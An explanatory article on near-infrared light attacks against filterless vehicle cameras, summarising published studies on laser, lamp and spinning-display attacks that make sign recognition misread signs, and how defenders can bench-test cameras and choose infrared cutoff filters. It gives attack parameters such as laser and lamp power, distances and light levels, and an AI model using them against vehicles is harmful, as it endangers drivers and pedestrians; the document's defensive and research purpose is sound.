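# Defending Vehicle Cameras Against Near-Infrared Attacks: Cutoff Filters, Software Detection and Sensor Fusion

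## How near-infrared light misleads a vehicle's camera

Near-infrared light lies just past the red end of the visible spectrum, at wavelengths of roughly 740 to 1,100 nanometres. People cannot see it, but the silicon sensors in digital cameras detect it. Most camera makers therefore put an infrared cutoff filter in front of the sensor, which is a piece of glass or a coating that passes visible light and blocks near-infrared. Some vehicle cameras have no such filter. Anyone with a suitable infrared lamp or laser can make these cameras record lights or patterns that the driver and other people on the street cannot see.

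Researchers had already misled sign-recognition software with stickers, posters and visible projections. Drivers can see these and still brake at a defaced stop sign, but they cannot see infrared light. They also cannot check the camera's view, because self-driving cars generally do not display it (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024, *Invisible Reflections*).

The camera usually works alongside other sensors. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, and also speed, because a moving object shifts the frequency of the echo. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) reports that both locate objects in three dimensions more accurately than a camera does, while the camera is better at identifying them. Sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate of the surroundings, often with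 weights that change with the conditions. *I Can See the Light* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), the first study of infrared attacks on cars, gives the example of an indoor car park, where radio interference lowers the weight of the radar. Weighting is little help with the number on a speed sign or the colour of a traffic light, though, because the car has to rely on the camera for those.

### Why the sensor registers light that people cannot see

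Each pixel of an image sensor contains a photodiode, a semiconductor device that turns light into electric current. A photon frees an electron there only if it has enough energy to lift the electron across the material's band gap. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. Silicon's band gap is about 1.12 electronvolts, so silicon can detect wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres. A green photon of 550 nanometres has about 2.25 electronvolts and an infrared photon of 850 nanometres about 1.46, so both can free electrons. The pixel collects these electrons but does not record which wavelength produced them.

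Sensitivity fades well before the limit. Silicon turns from opaque to transparent between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, according to *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), so a growing share of the light passes through the pixel without freeing electrons. At 1,000 nanometres a typical sensor might keep a tenth of its peak sensitivity. Manufacturers can also make sensors more sensitive to near-infrared light. Li and colleagues describe a sensor technology that converts 70% of the photons at 850 nanometres into electrons, and 50% at 940.

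The near-infrared range begins roughly where human vision ends, but that limit varies slightly between people, so the shortest wavelengths are not completely invisible. Wang and colleagues asked 100 men and 100 women what they could see. Three of the men and four of the women perceived light beyond 780 nanometres, and nobody perceived any beyond 900. Some sources classed as infrared also give off a deep red glow in the dark.

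A bare silicon pixel cannot tell colours apart, so a camera has a mosaic of tiny filters over its pixels, called the colour filter array. The usual layout, RGGB, repeats one red, two green and one blue filter. Some vehicle cameras use RCCB or RCCC instead, where C stands for a clear pixel with no colour filter. The coloured filters separate visible colours but are transparent to near-infrared, as *Incorporating Near-Infrared Information into Semantic Image Segmentation* (2014) explains. In an ordinary camera, a separate cutoff filter blocks infrared. Without it, infrared photons reach red, green and blue pixels alike, and the camera counts them as red, green and blue light.

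An infrared lamp looks coloured, rather than white or grey, because the three filters leak unequally. In the sensor that Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, very high red and blue values outnumbered very high green ones around the bright core of an infrared light, and red plus blue without green makes magenta. Wang and colleagues attribute the magenta to infrared being close to red, which explains the red but not the blue. The balance also varies between set-ups. Sato and colleagues found that their laser raised the blue channel most, while Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, found the largest effect in the red. The colour also depends on the surrounding light. With the same automotive camera, the laser spot looked orange in bright conditions and purple or pink in dim ones. Because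 of this variation, a defender cannot look for a single "infrared colour".

Near-infrared light is different from thermal infrared, the kind that shows a warm pedestrian in the dark. Warm objects emit thermal infrared, whereas near-infrared comes from the sun, a lamp or a laser and reflects off objects, as visible light does. Thermal infrared has wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, about ten times as long as near-infrared. Its photons carry too little energy to free electrons in silicon, so thermal cameras commonly use bolometers, tiny absorbers whose electrical resistance changes as the radiation warms them.

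### Why some vehicle cameras go without a filter

The main reason to leave out the cutoff filter is to help the camera see at night. Li and colleagues note that low-beam headlamps reach only about 60 metres, and the camera has to work with whatever light is reflected back. Light from halogen lamps, vehicles and the moon includes near-infrared, which a cutoff filter blocks. Without the filter, a camera collects more light in the same time, so it can use shorter exposures and handle a wider range of brightness. Wang and colleagues connect this in particular with RCCB and RCCC cameras, whose clear pixels are designed to gather as much light as possible. Removing the filter makes colours less natural, but this matters less to software that has to find a pedestrian on an unlit road than to a photographer.

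Zimmer and colleagues also list the cost of the filter and poorer detection of lane markings. They name sensing systems by Mobileye and Mercedes among those that stay sensitive to near-infrared light. They reported their findings to both companies, as well as to Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi.

The number of exposed cars on the road is much less clear. Manufacturers seldom publish the optical details of their cameras. Sato and colleagues cite the 2021 work as reporting that the Tesla Model 3 lacks filters, and they say in their conference slides that they confirmed one commodity car without a filter themselves. These cases show that filterless cameras reach customers, but they are too few to estimate what share of cars have them. A model's cameras can also change from one production year to the next.

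### The kinds of attack

The attacks differ mainly in where the light goes. A direct attack points an infrared source at the lens. A projected attack shines the light onto an object, usually a sign, and the camera picks up the reflection. An infrared display mounted at a sign falls between the two, since its light comes from the sign but shines towards the camera. Blinding is a direct attack meant to overwhelm the sensor, not to imitate anything.

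| Attack | What the camera records | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A bright magenta or reddish light where a person sees none | The software reports a phantom object, meaning something that is not there. Wang and colleagues made a Tesla show a false red traffic light and vehicles that did not exist, and upset another car's positioning in a car park |
| Projected | A discoloured patch or pattern on the face of a real sign | The software reports a different sign or none at all, as in the tests by Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues |
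| Infrared display at a sign | A glowing disc or segments of a disc in front of the sign | The software reports a different sign while the display is on and the right one when it is off, as in most tests by Kühr and colleagues |
| Blinding | A washed-out area, or a whole image without usable detail | The camera loses real objects, and the car may warn of a blocked camera or carry on with the remaining ones |

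A direct attack requires the attacker to keep the light on the lens of a moving car. Projected attacks are more practical on a public road because a sign stands still, which is one reason why the later studies concentrate on signs.

Blinding was easy to miss on the Tesla Model 3, although it seems the crudest of the four and the easiest to notice. Wang and colleagues found that the car warned of a blocked or blinded front camera only when they had blinded all three of its forward cameras. With two blinded, it gave no alert and relied on the third. Such a design makes sense, because dirt or low sun can disable a camera at any time and a driver would soon ignore constant warnings. But it also means that an attacker can disable the cameras that might have contradicted a false image without triggering a warning.

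### Three experiments with traffic signs

Sign-recognition software comes in two main forms. In a single-stage system, one network finds and identifies the sign. In a two-stage system, a detector finds the sign and cuts it out of the image, and a classifier then identifies it. All three studies below report an attack success rate, the share of images or trials in which the software gave the wrong output. In the tests from a moving car, the rate is the share of video frames, so a rate of 85% does not mean that 85 cars in 100 would have run the stop sign.

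Sato and colleagues reflected an infrared laser off two real aluminium signs, a stop sign and an American 25 mph speed limit sign. Indoors, with the camera 3 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in every trial against every model in the main test, in both single-stage and two-stage systems. As a control, they also placed the laser spot at random on each sign. On the stop sign, the random spot had no effect on three of the four models and fooled the fourth in 20% of trials. On the speed limit sign, it succeeded in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. They attribute the difference to contrast, since a laser spot stands out more on a white surface than on a red one. The speed limit sign is therefore easier to attack, and stray infrared alone is unlikely to make a model miss a stop sign.

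The attack was less effective against some of the software when conditions differed from those the team had prepared for. YOLOv3, a general-purpose detector, missed the stop sign every time at 6 metres, the distance the attack was designed for, but recognised it every time at 4, 5 and 7 metres. Patterns prepared against one stop-sign classifier also worked on another kind of network but had no effect on two others.

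For the outdoor tests, the team put the camera in a car and drove towards each sign from 12 metres away, at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, by day and by night. With an automotive camera, the classifiers misread the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames. They misread the stop sign in 85% to 100% of frames at night and somewhat fewer by day, with the lowest result in the series, 80.5%, at 13 km/h in daytime.

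A laser spot mostly makes the classifier misread a sign, and the attacker has little control over what it reports instead. Zimmer and colleagues wanted to control which wrong answer the classifier gave. They projected a pattern onto the sign with an ordinary infrared lamp instead of a laser, using equipment that cost less than $50. Control over the error matters for safety because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit may drive through a junction, while a car that can't identify the sign might slow down. They tested five goals: making the software read a speed limit as a lower one, read a speed limit as a higher one, read a stop sign as a speed limit, read any sign as any other, and fail to detect a sign.

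In the main tests with a stationary camera, the attack worked every time indoors and in 80% to 100% of trials outdoors. Indoors it did less well with a second camera, at 90%, and from some other camera positions. The team then mounted the camera at the rear-view mirror and drove past the sign from 30 metres away. The results, as a share of frames, were these:

| Goal | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
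| Speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not found | 79.8% | 85.7% |

At 10 km/h, the fourth row of the table is lower than the first three, even though getting any wrong answer should be easier than getting a particular one. Zimmer and colleagues used different patterns for each goal, and they attribute some of the variation to small changes in the driving path and to testing over several hours. Differences of a few points between the rows probably mean little, but the general level of the results is convincing. The team also checked throughout that the software still classified the sign correctly when the lamp was on but its light had no pattern, which is convincing evidence that the pattern caused the errors rather than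 the infrared light itself.

Kühr and colleagues placed a spinning infrared display in front of the sign. The display looks nearly transparent to a person, but a camera whose exposure lasts at least one full rotation records the moving lights as a glowing disc. Unlike with a sticker, an attacker can switch the light on for one particular car and off for the next.

The team filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres and ran the images through 12 models. This was the broadest of the three comparisons, and its results varied the most, with attack success rates from 0% to 100%. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. It misread the 30 km/h sign in only 3% to 17% of frames at 5 metres, but in 56% to 100% at longer distances. The team had not used ten of the models to choose the position of the display.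 At 5 metres, most of these ten made no errors on the stop sign, but at 15 metres most failed almost completely.

The attack still works if the car reads the sign correctly only at 5 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in a little over a third of a second, which is too little time to stop. A plain accuracy figure gives equal weight to correct readings at 5 and 20 metres, even though the one at 5 metres is far less useful on the road.

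In the driving test, the team drove toward the 30 km/h sign five times in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h, and evaluated seven models. Five models were wrong in at least 58% of frames in every run, and the other two were wrong in 23% to 64% of frames. With the infrared lights off and the display still turning, nearly all the models classified nearly all the images correctly, so the errors came from the infrared, not the hardware in front of the sign.

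### How far the evidence reaches

Safety rules and the size of the test sites kept all the driving tests slow, at 10, 13 or 30 km/h. Higher speed gives the software fewer frames of each sign and adds motion blur, which could weaken an attack that depends on a fine pattern. But higher speed also leaves less time to recover from a wrong reading. None of the three studies measured which effect is stronger.

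Daylight is a firmer limit. Sato and colleagues' "daytime" condition was 982 lux, and Zimmer and colleagues worked at up to about 1,100. Direct sunlight is around 100,000 lux and contains plenty of near-infrared, which competes with the attacker's light. In the lamp study's simulations, the rate at which higher speed limits were misread as the lowest one fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000. The laser team considered its attack unlikely to work in strong sunshine without a laser of the most hazardous class, and did not try it. The spinning display cannot work in bright daylight because the camera's exposures become too short to capture a full turn. These attacks are therefore mainly a threat at night, at dusk, in shade and in covered places such as car parks and tunnels, where a filterless camera is also most useful.

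The largest doubt is whether these attacks would fool the software in production cars. All three teams tested research models, mostly trained on public sets of sign images, and none tested its infrared pattern on a production car's sign recognition. Attacks that work on research models can be much less effective on real cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they tried an attack on a recognition model it wasn't designed for. In the cars, only 2 of 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Those two worked every time, however, so a low average doesn't rule out a serious risk for particular cars.

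One likely cause is that the commercial systems stored a sign once they had recognised it and kept it until the car had passed, however long that took. An attack on such a system has to hide the sign at every moment when the system could recognise it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others, the chance that it hides the sign throughout is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Real video frames are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but hiding a sign throughout is still harder than hiding it at a single moment. The lamp attack hid signs in 80% to 86% of frames, and the remaining frames might well be enough for a car with this kind of memory to recognise the sign.

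The same memory helps the attacker when the sign is false, because a single recognition can be enough to store it. If the software misreads a speed limit at 20 metres, the wrong limit could remain stored even if the camera gets a clean view at 5 metres. Whether it does depends on how the car resolves conflicts between earlier and later readings of the same sign, which none of the infrared studies tested.

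## Testing whether a vehicle's cameras are exposed

Every attack described so far needs near-infrared light to get from the road to the sensor. Whether it does depends on the windscreen, the lens and its coatings, the cutoff filter if the camera has one, and the colour filter array. A windscreen can weaken the light before it reaches a filterless camera, and a strong lamp can still show up in a camera whose filter blocks that wavelength poorly. So the defender's first step is to measure how the complete camera responds to near-infrared light behind the vehicle's own glass.

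### How much light reaches the sensor

Each part passes a certain fraction of the light, and the fractions multiply. At any one wavelength:

response = windscreen × lens × cutoff filter × colour filter × sensor

The last term is the share of arriving photons that the sensor converts into electrons. All five values must be for the same wavelength, because glass that lets through nearly all green light can block much of the light at 940 nanometres.

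Existing windscreens pass about 70% of visible light, according to the glassmaker AGC. Eastman's *Stay cool and connected with Saflex* specifies at least 25% transmission between 850 and 900 nanometres for a windscreen product meant to work with sensors. *Windshield with Enhanced Infrared Reflectivity Enables Packaging a Driver Monitor System* describes a prototype that reflects more than 85% of the light at 940 nanometres, so less than 15% can pass. The example below uses sensor values for the infrared-enhanced type described earlier. It assumes that the lens and colour filters pass all the light, which makes the response somewhat too high.

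| | 850 nm, sensor-friendly windscreen | 940 nm, reflecting windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 0.25 (minimum) | 0.15 (maximum) |
| Lens and colour filter | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Sensor | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Response without a cutoff filter | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Response with a filter of optical density 2 | 0.00175 | 0.00075 |

The windscreen helps, but not much. A windscreen that passes 25% of near-infrared light has an optical density of 0.6, and one that passes 15% has a density of about 0.8. An attacker whose lamp spreads its light can make up for the first by halving the distance to the car, and for the second by coming about 2.6 times closer. To make up for a filter of density 2, the attacker would have to come ten times closer.

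Glass also varies too much for one transmission value to apply to all cars. AGC Automotive offers a coated windscreen that passes 30% of the sun's energy, compared with 55% for standard green glass. These percentages cover the whole solar spectrum, including visible light, so they can't be used in the calculation above. Figures measured under SAE International's *Spectral Transmission Test* (2020), a standard method for measuring the solar and visible transmittance of vehicle glass, have the same problem. A tester needs the glass's transmission at each wavelength, either from the glassmaker or from a spectrometer.

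The glass in front of a sensor may also differ from the rest of the windscreen. The patent *Glass for autonomous car* describes glazing with an infrared filter that leaves a clear zone for a sensor working between 750 and 1,050 nanometres. A camera that shares that zone loses the protection the rest of the glass would give it. Replacing a windscreen can change a camera's exposure for the same reason, even if the new glass looks identical to the original.

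### A bench test

The test needs the complete camera, a piece of the production windscreen at its angle in the car, and lamps of known wavelength. LEDs at about 850 and 940 nanometres are a good start because infrared lamps commonly use these wavelengths. In the 2021 infrared study, Wang and colleagues tested two Sony sensors with both lamps, and each sensor detected both, though not equally strongly. A third lamp near 780 or 800 nanometres is worth adding because a filter that works well at 850 may let some of this light through, and because Sato and colleagues used a 780-nanometre laser for most of their tests and Zimmer and colleagues used an 808-nanometre lamp.

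The reference is a green LED, which every type of vehicle camera should register well. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the exposure time and gain at the values the car uses by day, and take a picture with all lamps off.
2. Shine the green lamp through a diffusing screen in front of the windscreen, and note how far the pixel values rise. Keep them below the sensor's maximum.
3. Put an infrared lamp in its place and adjust the brightness until the pixel values rise by the same amount.
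4. Measure the light from each lamp with a calibrated meter in front of the windscreen. Multiply each power reading by the wavelength, which gives a number proportional to the photons.
5. Divide the green number by the infrared number to get the camera's infrared-to-visible ratio.
6. Repeat for the other infrared lamps, for each colour of pixel, at the night settings and without the windscreen.

Matching the pixel values avoids the common error of assuming that they are proportional to the light received, since many vehicle cameras compress bright parts of the image. Putting a filter that blocks visible light in front of the infrared lamp rules out the lamp's faint red glow as the cause of the signal. The lamps should be weak and diffuse enough to be safe for the eyes, since people do not blink or look away from a light they cannot see.

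Exposure settings affect the test because a camera on automatic exposure adjusts to the surrounding light. When Sato and colleagues turned up the room lights, the brightness their laser added to the image fell with the logarithm of the light level. A camera tested on automatic exposure in a bright laboratory could therefore look much safer than it is on a dark road.

A ratio above 0.01 at any wavelength is a reasonable sign that the camera is exposed. At a ratio of 0.01, an attacker needs 100 times as many infrared photons as green ones for the same effect on the image. This limit is a working rule, not an industry standard. In the worked example, the camera without a filter has a ratio of about 0.36 at 850 nanometres if its sensor converts 70% of green photons. The filter reduces the ratio to 0.0036.

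Even with a lower ratio, a strong lamp may show up in a long night exposure, so the tester should also check the processed night image. The lamp should be as far away as an attacker might stand, and pointed once at the camera and once at a real sign. If a spot or tint appears, the camera is exposed to lamps of that strength.

Testing whether the software still reads a sign correctly under a plain infrared lamp is not enough, because the errors may depend on a pattern in the light.

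Some cars do not let a tester see the camera's images, so the tester can only watch the dashboard. If the car responds to the lamp, its camera is exposed, but a lack of response proves little. The Tesla in the 2021 study did not show the false traffic light when the lamp was too weak, and identified it as an obstacle when the lamp was too low. In both cases the software may have ignored light that the camera recorded.

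### Which production cameras lack a filter

The best evidence concerns the Tesla Model 3. It responded to the infrared lamps in the 2021 study, so the light clearly reached its sensors. This shows that the car was exposed, but it does not quite prove that the filter is missing, because the team did not take the cameras apart. They used lamps of 20 and 30 watts for the false traffic light. Behind a filter of density 2, a 30-watt lamp would look as bright as a 0.3-watt lamp without one, and a camera could probably still see that from a few metres away at night.

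There is less evidence on other makers. Zimmer and colleagues give no measurement or teardown of the Mobileye and Mercedes systems they name. They also mention patents on infrared-sensitive vehicle cameras, which show that companies are interested in the idea but not that they install such cameras. Their own experiments used separate camera modules, one of them a Raspberry Pi camera sold without a filter. In the driving tests they mounted the camera at the rear-view mirror, presumably behind the windscreen, in which case that car's glass did not stop the attack.

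They also name a module for vehicles, the STURDeCAM88, as having no filter. The maker's product page, e-con Systems' *STURDeCAM88*, lists the sensor, the lens and a sample price of $399, but not whether the module has an infrared filter. A sample is cheap enough to bench-test, which would quickly settle the question for the module but not for any car.

Sato and colleagues tested the attack on two automotive cameras. For the one with an OmniVision OV10635 sensor, they used a version "with the IR filter removed". At least one camera made for vehicles therefore came with an IR filter, and the attack only works without one. The main text of their paper mentions no such change to the other camera, an onsemi model that Baidu has used in its Apollo self-driving platform. The high success rates on both cameras show what happens without a filter, but they don't show how often cars lack one.

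| Camera | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, forward and side cameras | The car responded to infrared lamps | Exposed, at least in the car tested |
| Mobileye and Mercedes systems | Named as infrared-sensitive, without a published test | Worth testing |
| STURDeCAM88 module | Named as filterless, while the maker's page does not mention a filter | Worth testing |
| Automotive camera with OV10635 sensor | Researchers removed its filter | Had a filter originally |

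Together, these findings are firm evidence that one car model is exposed and a good reason to suspect that others are too. Manufacturers seldom publish filter details, so a fleet operator will usually have to ask them for the filter's transmission curve for each camera and model year.

Some cameras on a car may be exposed to near-infrared attacks while others are not. According to Wang and colleagues, forward and side cameras usually have RCCB or RCCC arrays, while rear cameras usually have RGGB. RGGB cameras can also register infrared, so knowing the array type is not a substitute for testing the camera.

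### Do laboratory results carry over to production cars?

A car with an exposed camera may still read signs correctly. In the sticker tests on commercial cars described earlier, only 2 of 30 combinations worked. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the 2021 infrared study) ran those tests on 2023 and 2024 models from leading US brands.

Both successful attacks affected the same car, and only its reading of stop signs. It read the altered speed limit signs correctly in every run. One of the successful methods had worked only 18.9% of the time against unfamiliar models in its original paper, while a method that had worked 89.8% of the time failed in all four cars. Success rates on research models are therefore a poor guide to which cars are vulnerable, and results for one type of sign are weak evidence about another.

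The team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems high. To keep the tested cars anonymous, the team counted every car sold by five brands, although it had tested only one model from each of four brands.

They also measured how long the cars keep a detected sign stored. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after a minute. The team then recalculated the success rate of one published attack method to account for this storage. Against research models it had not been designed for, the method hid a real sign in 12.4% of cases but created a false one in 64.2%. Because a car can store a sign after it disappears, brief false readings deserve more attention in a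 test than their share of the video frames suggests.

None of this gives a success rate for infrared, because the stickers were visible and the tests took place in 25,000 to 30,000 lux, far brighter than the light in which the infrared sign attacks worked. The study is more useful as a model for testing a complete car. It judged each run by what the car displayed when the driver needed the information, rather than by single frames. For speed limits, that was after the car had passed the sign, which was also when the three cars that could read speed limits first showed a new one. A tester who parks in front of an illuminated sign and watches the dashboard would therefore see no effect, regardless of what the camera recorded.

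### Which driving functions rest on the camera alone

An exposed camera matters most when no other sensor is used to check it, so an inventory should record which sensors each function uses, not just the sensors the car has. The Lincoln MKZ that lost its position in the 2021 car-park experiment had four lidars, two radars and eight ultrasonic sensors. But its positioning method relied on matching points between camera images, and it matched one infrared light to another by mistake. The car needed six interventions in about 0.27 miles.

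| Function | Camera alone? | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed limits | Often, unless the car also has the limit in its map | Which source the car follows when the two disagree |
| Reading stop signs | Often, unless a map marks the junction | Whether the car reads stop signs at all, since only two of the four commercial cars did |
| Recognising the colour of a traffic light | Usually | Whether the car acts on the colour or only displays it |
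| Detecting vehicles and pedestrians | Only if no lidar or radar covers the same area | Whether the car brakes on the camera's word alone |
| Following lane markings | Usually | What the car does when it loses the markings |
| Positioning without a satellite signal | Depends on the method | Whether lidar data enter the calculation |

Of the camera functions listed, sign reading applies to the most cars. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands read signs with a windscreen camera. A car's exposure can also change along a route. Zimmer and colleagues note that map data are often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones, so a car that can check speed limits against its map for most of a journey may have to rely on the camera alone at roadworks.

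## Choosing an infrared cutoff filter, and what it stops

If the bench test shows that a camera is exposed, the most direct remedy is a filter that keeps near-infrared light away from the sensor. Wang and colleagues considered this the easiest defence against their lamps, and more robust than their own detection software because a filter works the same way in all driving conditions. But camera makers usually choose filters to get natural colours, and a filter that blocks enough infrared for that purpose may still let through enough for an attack. The protection depends on how much infrared the filter passes, at which wavelengths and at which angles.

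### Absorbing glass and interference coatings

One way to block near-infrared is with absorbing glass, which is bluish, typically contains copper oxide, and turns infrared light into heat. The glass passes a fraction e^(−αd) of the light, where d is its thickness and α is how strongly it absorbs at a given wavelength. If a plate passes 10% of the light, one twice as thick passes 1%. *NIR cutoff filter for true color imaging sensors* (Biertümpfel and Reichel, 2013) describes a glass 0.3 millimetres thick that passes almost 90% of the light at 500 nanometres but less than 10% over most of the near-infrared. A thicker plate would absorb more infrared but also more red, because the glass has no sharp boundary between the wavelengths it passes and absorbs.

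The other way is an interference coating, a stack of very thin transparent layers on clear glass. Each boundary between two layers reflects a little light. At the wavelengths the coating blocks, the reflected waves reinforce one another, so the coating reflects nearly all the light. A coating can go from passing light to blocking it within a few tens of nanometres of wavelength. It is also cheaper, so many manufacturers use a coating alone.

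Coatings have two drawbacks. The range of wavelengths they block changes with the angle of the light, and the infrared they reflect stays inside the camera. It bounces off the lenses, meets the filter again at a steeper angle and may then pass through. Biertümpfel and Reichel show a photograph of two candles with upside-down, falsely coloured copies of the flames. An infrared lamp pointed at a car's camera could produce similar ghost images away from the lamp's position, though none of the infrared attack studies tested this. Biertümpfel and Reichel both work for the glassmaker Schott, which sells absorbing glass, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the optics they describe is well established.

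The design they recommend combines the two methods, using absorbing glass with an anti-reflection coating on one side and an infrared-blocking coating on the other. A glass that passes 10% of the infrared and a coating that passes 1% would together pass about 0.1%. The glass also reduces ghost images by absorbing infrared that would otherwise bounce around in the lens.

The filter is usually a flat plate between the last lens and the sensor. Biertümpfel and Reichel also suggest making the first lens out of absorbing glass, with the coating on its front surface, where it reflects infrared back out of the camera. This saves space but requires more uniform glass than a flat plate does. In their simulations, small variations in the glass of a lens blurred the image noticeably, while the same variations in a plate hardly affected it.

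The filter also has to be durable, because a camera behind a windscreen goes through years of heat, frost and condensation. SCHOTT's *NIR Cut Filters* lists some glasses for their resistance to humidity and others for their steep cutoff, so a car maker has to check both properties.

### How to read a transmission curve

A filter's transmission curve shows the share of light that passes through at each wavelength. For a good cutoff filter, the curve is high from violet to red, falls steeply and then stays close to zero across the near-infrared. The cutoff wavelength is where transmission falls to 50%.

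Transmission values near zero matter most for security, but they are hard to read on a linear scale, where 1% and 0.01% look the same. Optical density, the negative base-10 logarithm of the transmission, is more useful here. A transmission of 10% is a density of 1, 1% is a density of 2 and 0.1% is a density of 3. When light passes through two filters, their densities add.

FLIR's *Infrared Cut-Off Filters* gives a typical specification, for the filter in the company's colour cameras:

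| Wavelength | Share of light that passes |
|---|---|
| 400 to 420 nm (violet) | Over 80% |
| 420 to 650 nm (blue to red) | Over 85% |
| 680 nm, give or take 10 nm | 50% |
| 750 to 1,100 nm (near-infrared) | 1% on average, under 3% everywhere |

The filter is a 1-millimetre plate of B270, a clear glass, so presumably a coating blocks the infrared. FLIR makes these cameras for industry, not cars, but the figures are a good example of what a buyer might get.

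A lamp or laser emits in a narrow band, so a filter's protection against it depends on the transmission in that band, not the average over the near-infrared. A filter could average 1% and still pass almost 3% at 850 nanometres, where infrared lamps are common. The specification gives only one value between 650 and 750 nanometres, although transmission falls from 85% to below 3% in this range. A buyer should ask for the full curve and the maximum transmission the maker guarantees at 780, 808, 850 and 940 nanometres.

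### How much stronger an attacker's light has to be

If the filter passes 1% of the infrared, a source must be about 100 times stronger to give the same signal as without the filter, but only about 33 times stronger if the filter passes 3%. This assumes the signal is proportional to the light, which holds until the pixels saturate.

Two filters can both meet the FLIR specification and still give different results on the bench test. In the earlier example, a filter that passes 1% at 850 nanometres brought the infrared-to-visible ratio well below the limit of 0.01. One that passes 3% would lower it only to 0.011, and the camera would fail.

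In the 2021 Tesla experiments, Wang and colleagues used lamps that emitted mainly at 780 to 850 nanometres, within the range the FLIR filter blocks. With a 30-watt lamp, the car reported the false red traffic light from up to about 10 metres away. Below 15 watts, it did not report the light at any distance. Assuming the car had no filter, the following table shows what would change if it had one.

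| | Filter passes 1% | Filter passes 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 W lamp would look like a lamp of | 0.3 W | 0.9 W |
| Power needed to reach the car's 15 W minimum | 1,500 W | 500 W |
| Power needed to match the 30 W lamp | 3,000 W | 1,000 W |

An ordinary filter leaves a comfortable margin against this attack. Even with the weaker filter, the 30-watt lamp would be about 17 times too weak to make the car report a traffic light. A strong enough lamp, at 500 watts or more, would be hard to hide in or near a traffic light because it would need a large power supply and cooling. The camera might still record a small spot from the 30-watt lamp at night, which is harmless if the software ignores it.

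The margin is smaller for lasers. Sato and colleagues misled sign recognition with a 26-milliwatt laser from up to 25 metres away. The filter would raise the laser power needed to 2.6 watts, or about 0.9 watts in the worst case. Both are above 500 milliwatts, where the most hazardous laser class begins. Such lasers exist, so the filter does not rule out the attack. It does make the attack easier to notice, and more dangerous because a beam of that strength can injure anyone who looks into it and, at close range, even someone who looks at its reflection.

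Attacks on signs also depend on the ratio of infrared to visible light on the sign, so they work better in dark surroundings. The 12-watt lamp that Zimmer and colleagues used produced clear patterns in light of up to 1,100 lux. With a filter that passes 1% of the infrared, the lamp would have the same effect only at about 11 lux or less, and with one that passes 3%, the limit would be about 33 lux. An unlit road at night can be darker than either. The headlamp rules that Zimmer and colleagues cite allow at most about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres ahead, which is between the two figures.

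By this estimate, an ordinary filter might not fully protect sign recognition on the darkest roads. The real risk is probably lower, because signs reflect headlamp light back towards the car but send most of the light from a roadside lamp elsewhere. Zimmer and colleagues also state that a filter completely masks their patterns, although they give no measurements. A filter of density 3 would be enough, because the lamp would then work only in surroundings of about 1 lux or less. Absorbing glass combined with a coating can reach that density.

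### Why the edge of the image needs separate attention

Most filter specifications apply to light that arrives straight on. Light heading for the edge of the image usually reaches the filter at an angle, and Edmund Optics' *what happens when an optical filter is tilted* explains that this has the same effect as tilting the filter. The spectral curve of an interference coating then shifts towards shorter wavelengths.

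This may seem the wrong way round, since slanted light travels further through each layer. But the coating depends on the difference in path between the waves reflected at the top and the bottom of a layer, and that difference shrinks when the light is slanted, as ING's *Calculation of Central Wavelength*, a guide for telescope users, explains. For a layer of thickness d and refractive index n, the difference is 2nd·cos θ′, where θ′ is the angle inside the layer. The law of refraction gives sin θ′ = sin θ/n, where θ is the angle in air. Every wavelength on the curve therefore shifts by the same factor, cos θ′:

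λ(θ) = λ₀ · √(1 − (sin θ/n)²)

Here λ₀ is the cutoff wavelength for light that arrives straight on, and n is now an effective index for the whole stack of layers. With n = 2 and an angle of 30 degrees, (sin θ)/n is 0.25 and the square root is 0.968, so the 680-nanometre cutoff moves to about 658 nanometres.

| Angle at the filter | 50% point | End of the range with over 85% transmission |
|---|---|---|
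| 0° | 680 nm | 650 nm |
| 10° | 677 nm | 648 nm |
| 20° | 670 nm | 640 nm |
| 30° | 658 nm | 629 nm |

The value at 30 degrees is an estimate. ING's guide gives the formula for tilts of less than 30 degrees, but EOC's *Optical Infrared Interference Filters* limits it to tilts of less than 10 degrees and warns that at 30 degrees or more the transmission can fall and its curve can change shape. The effective index also varies, from 1.7 to over 2.5 in EOC's own filters, which work at longer infrared wavelengths. At 30 degrees, an index of 1.7 would put the cutoff at 650 nanometres, and an index of 2.5 would put it at 666.

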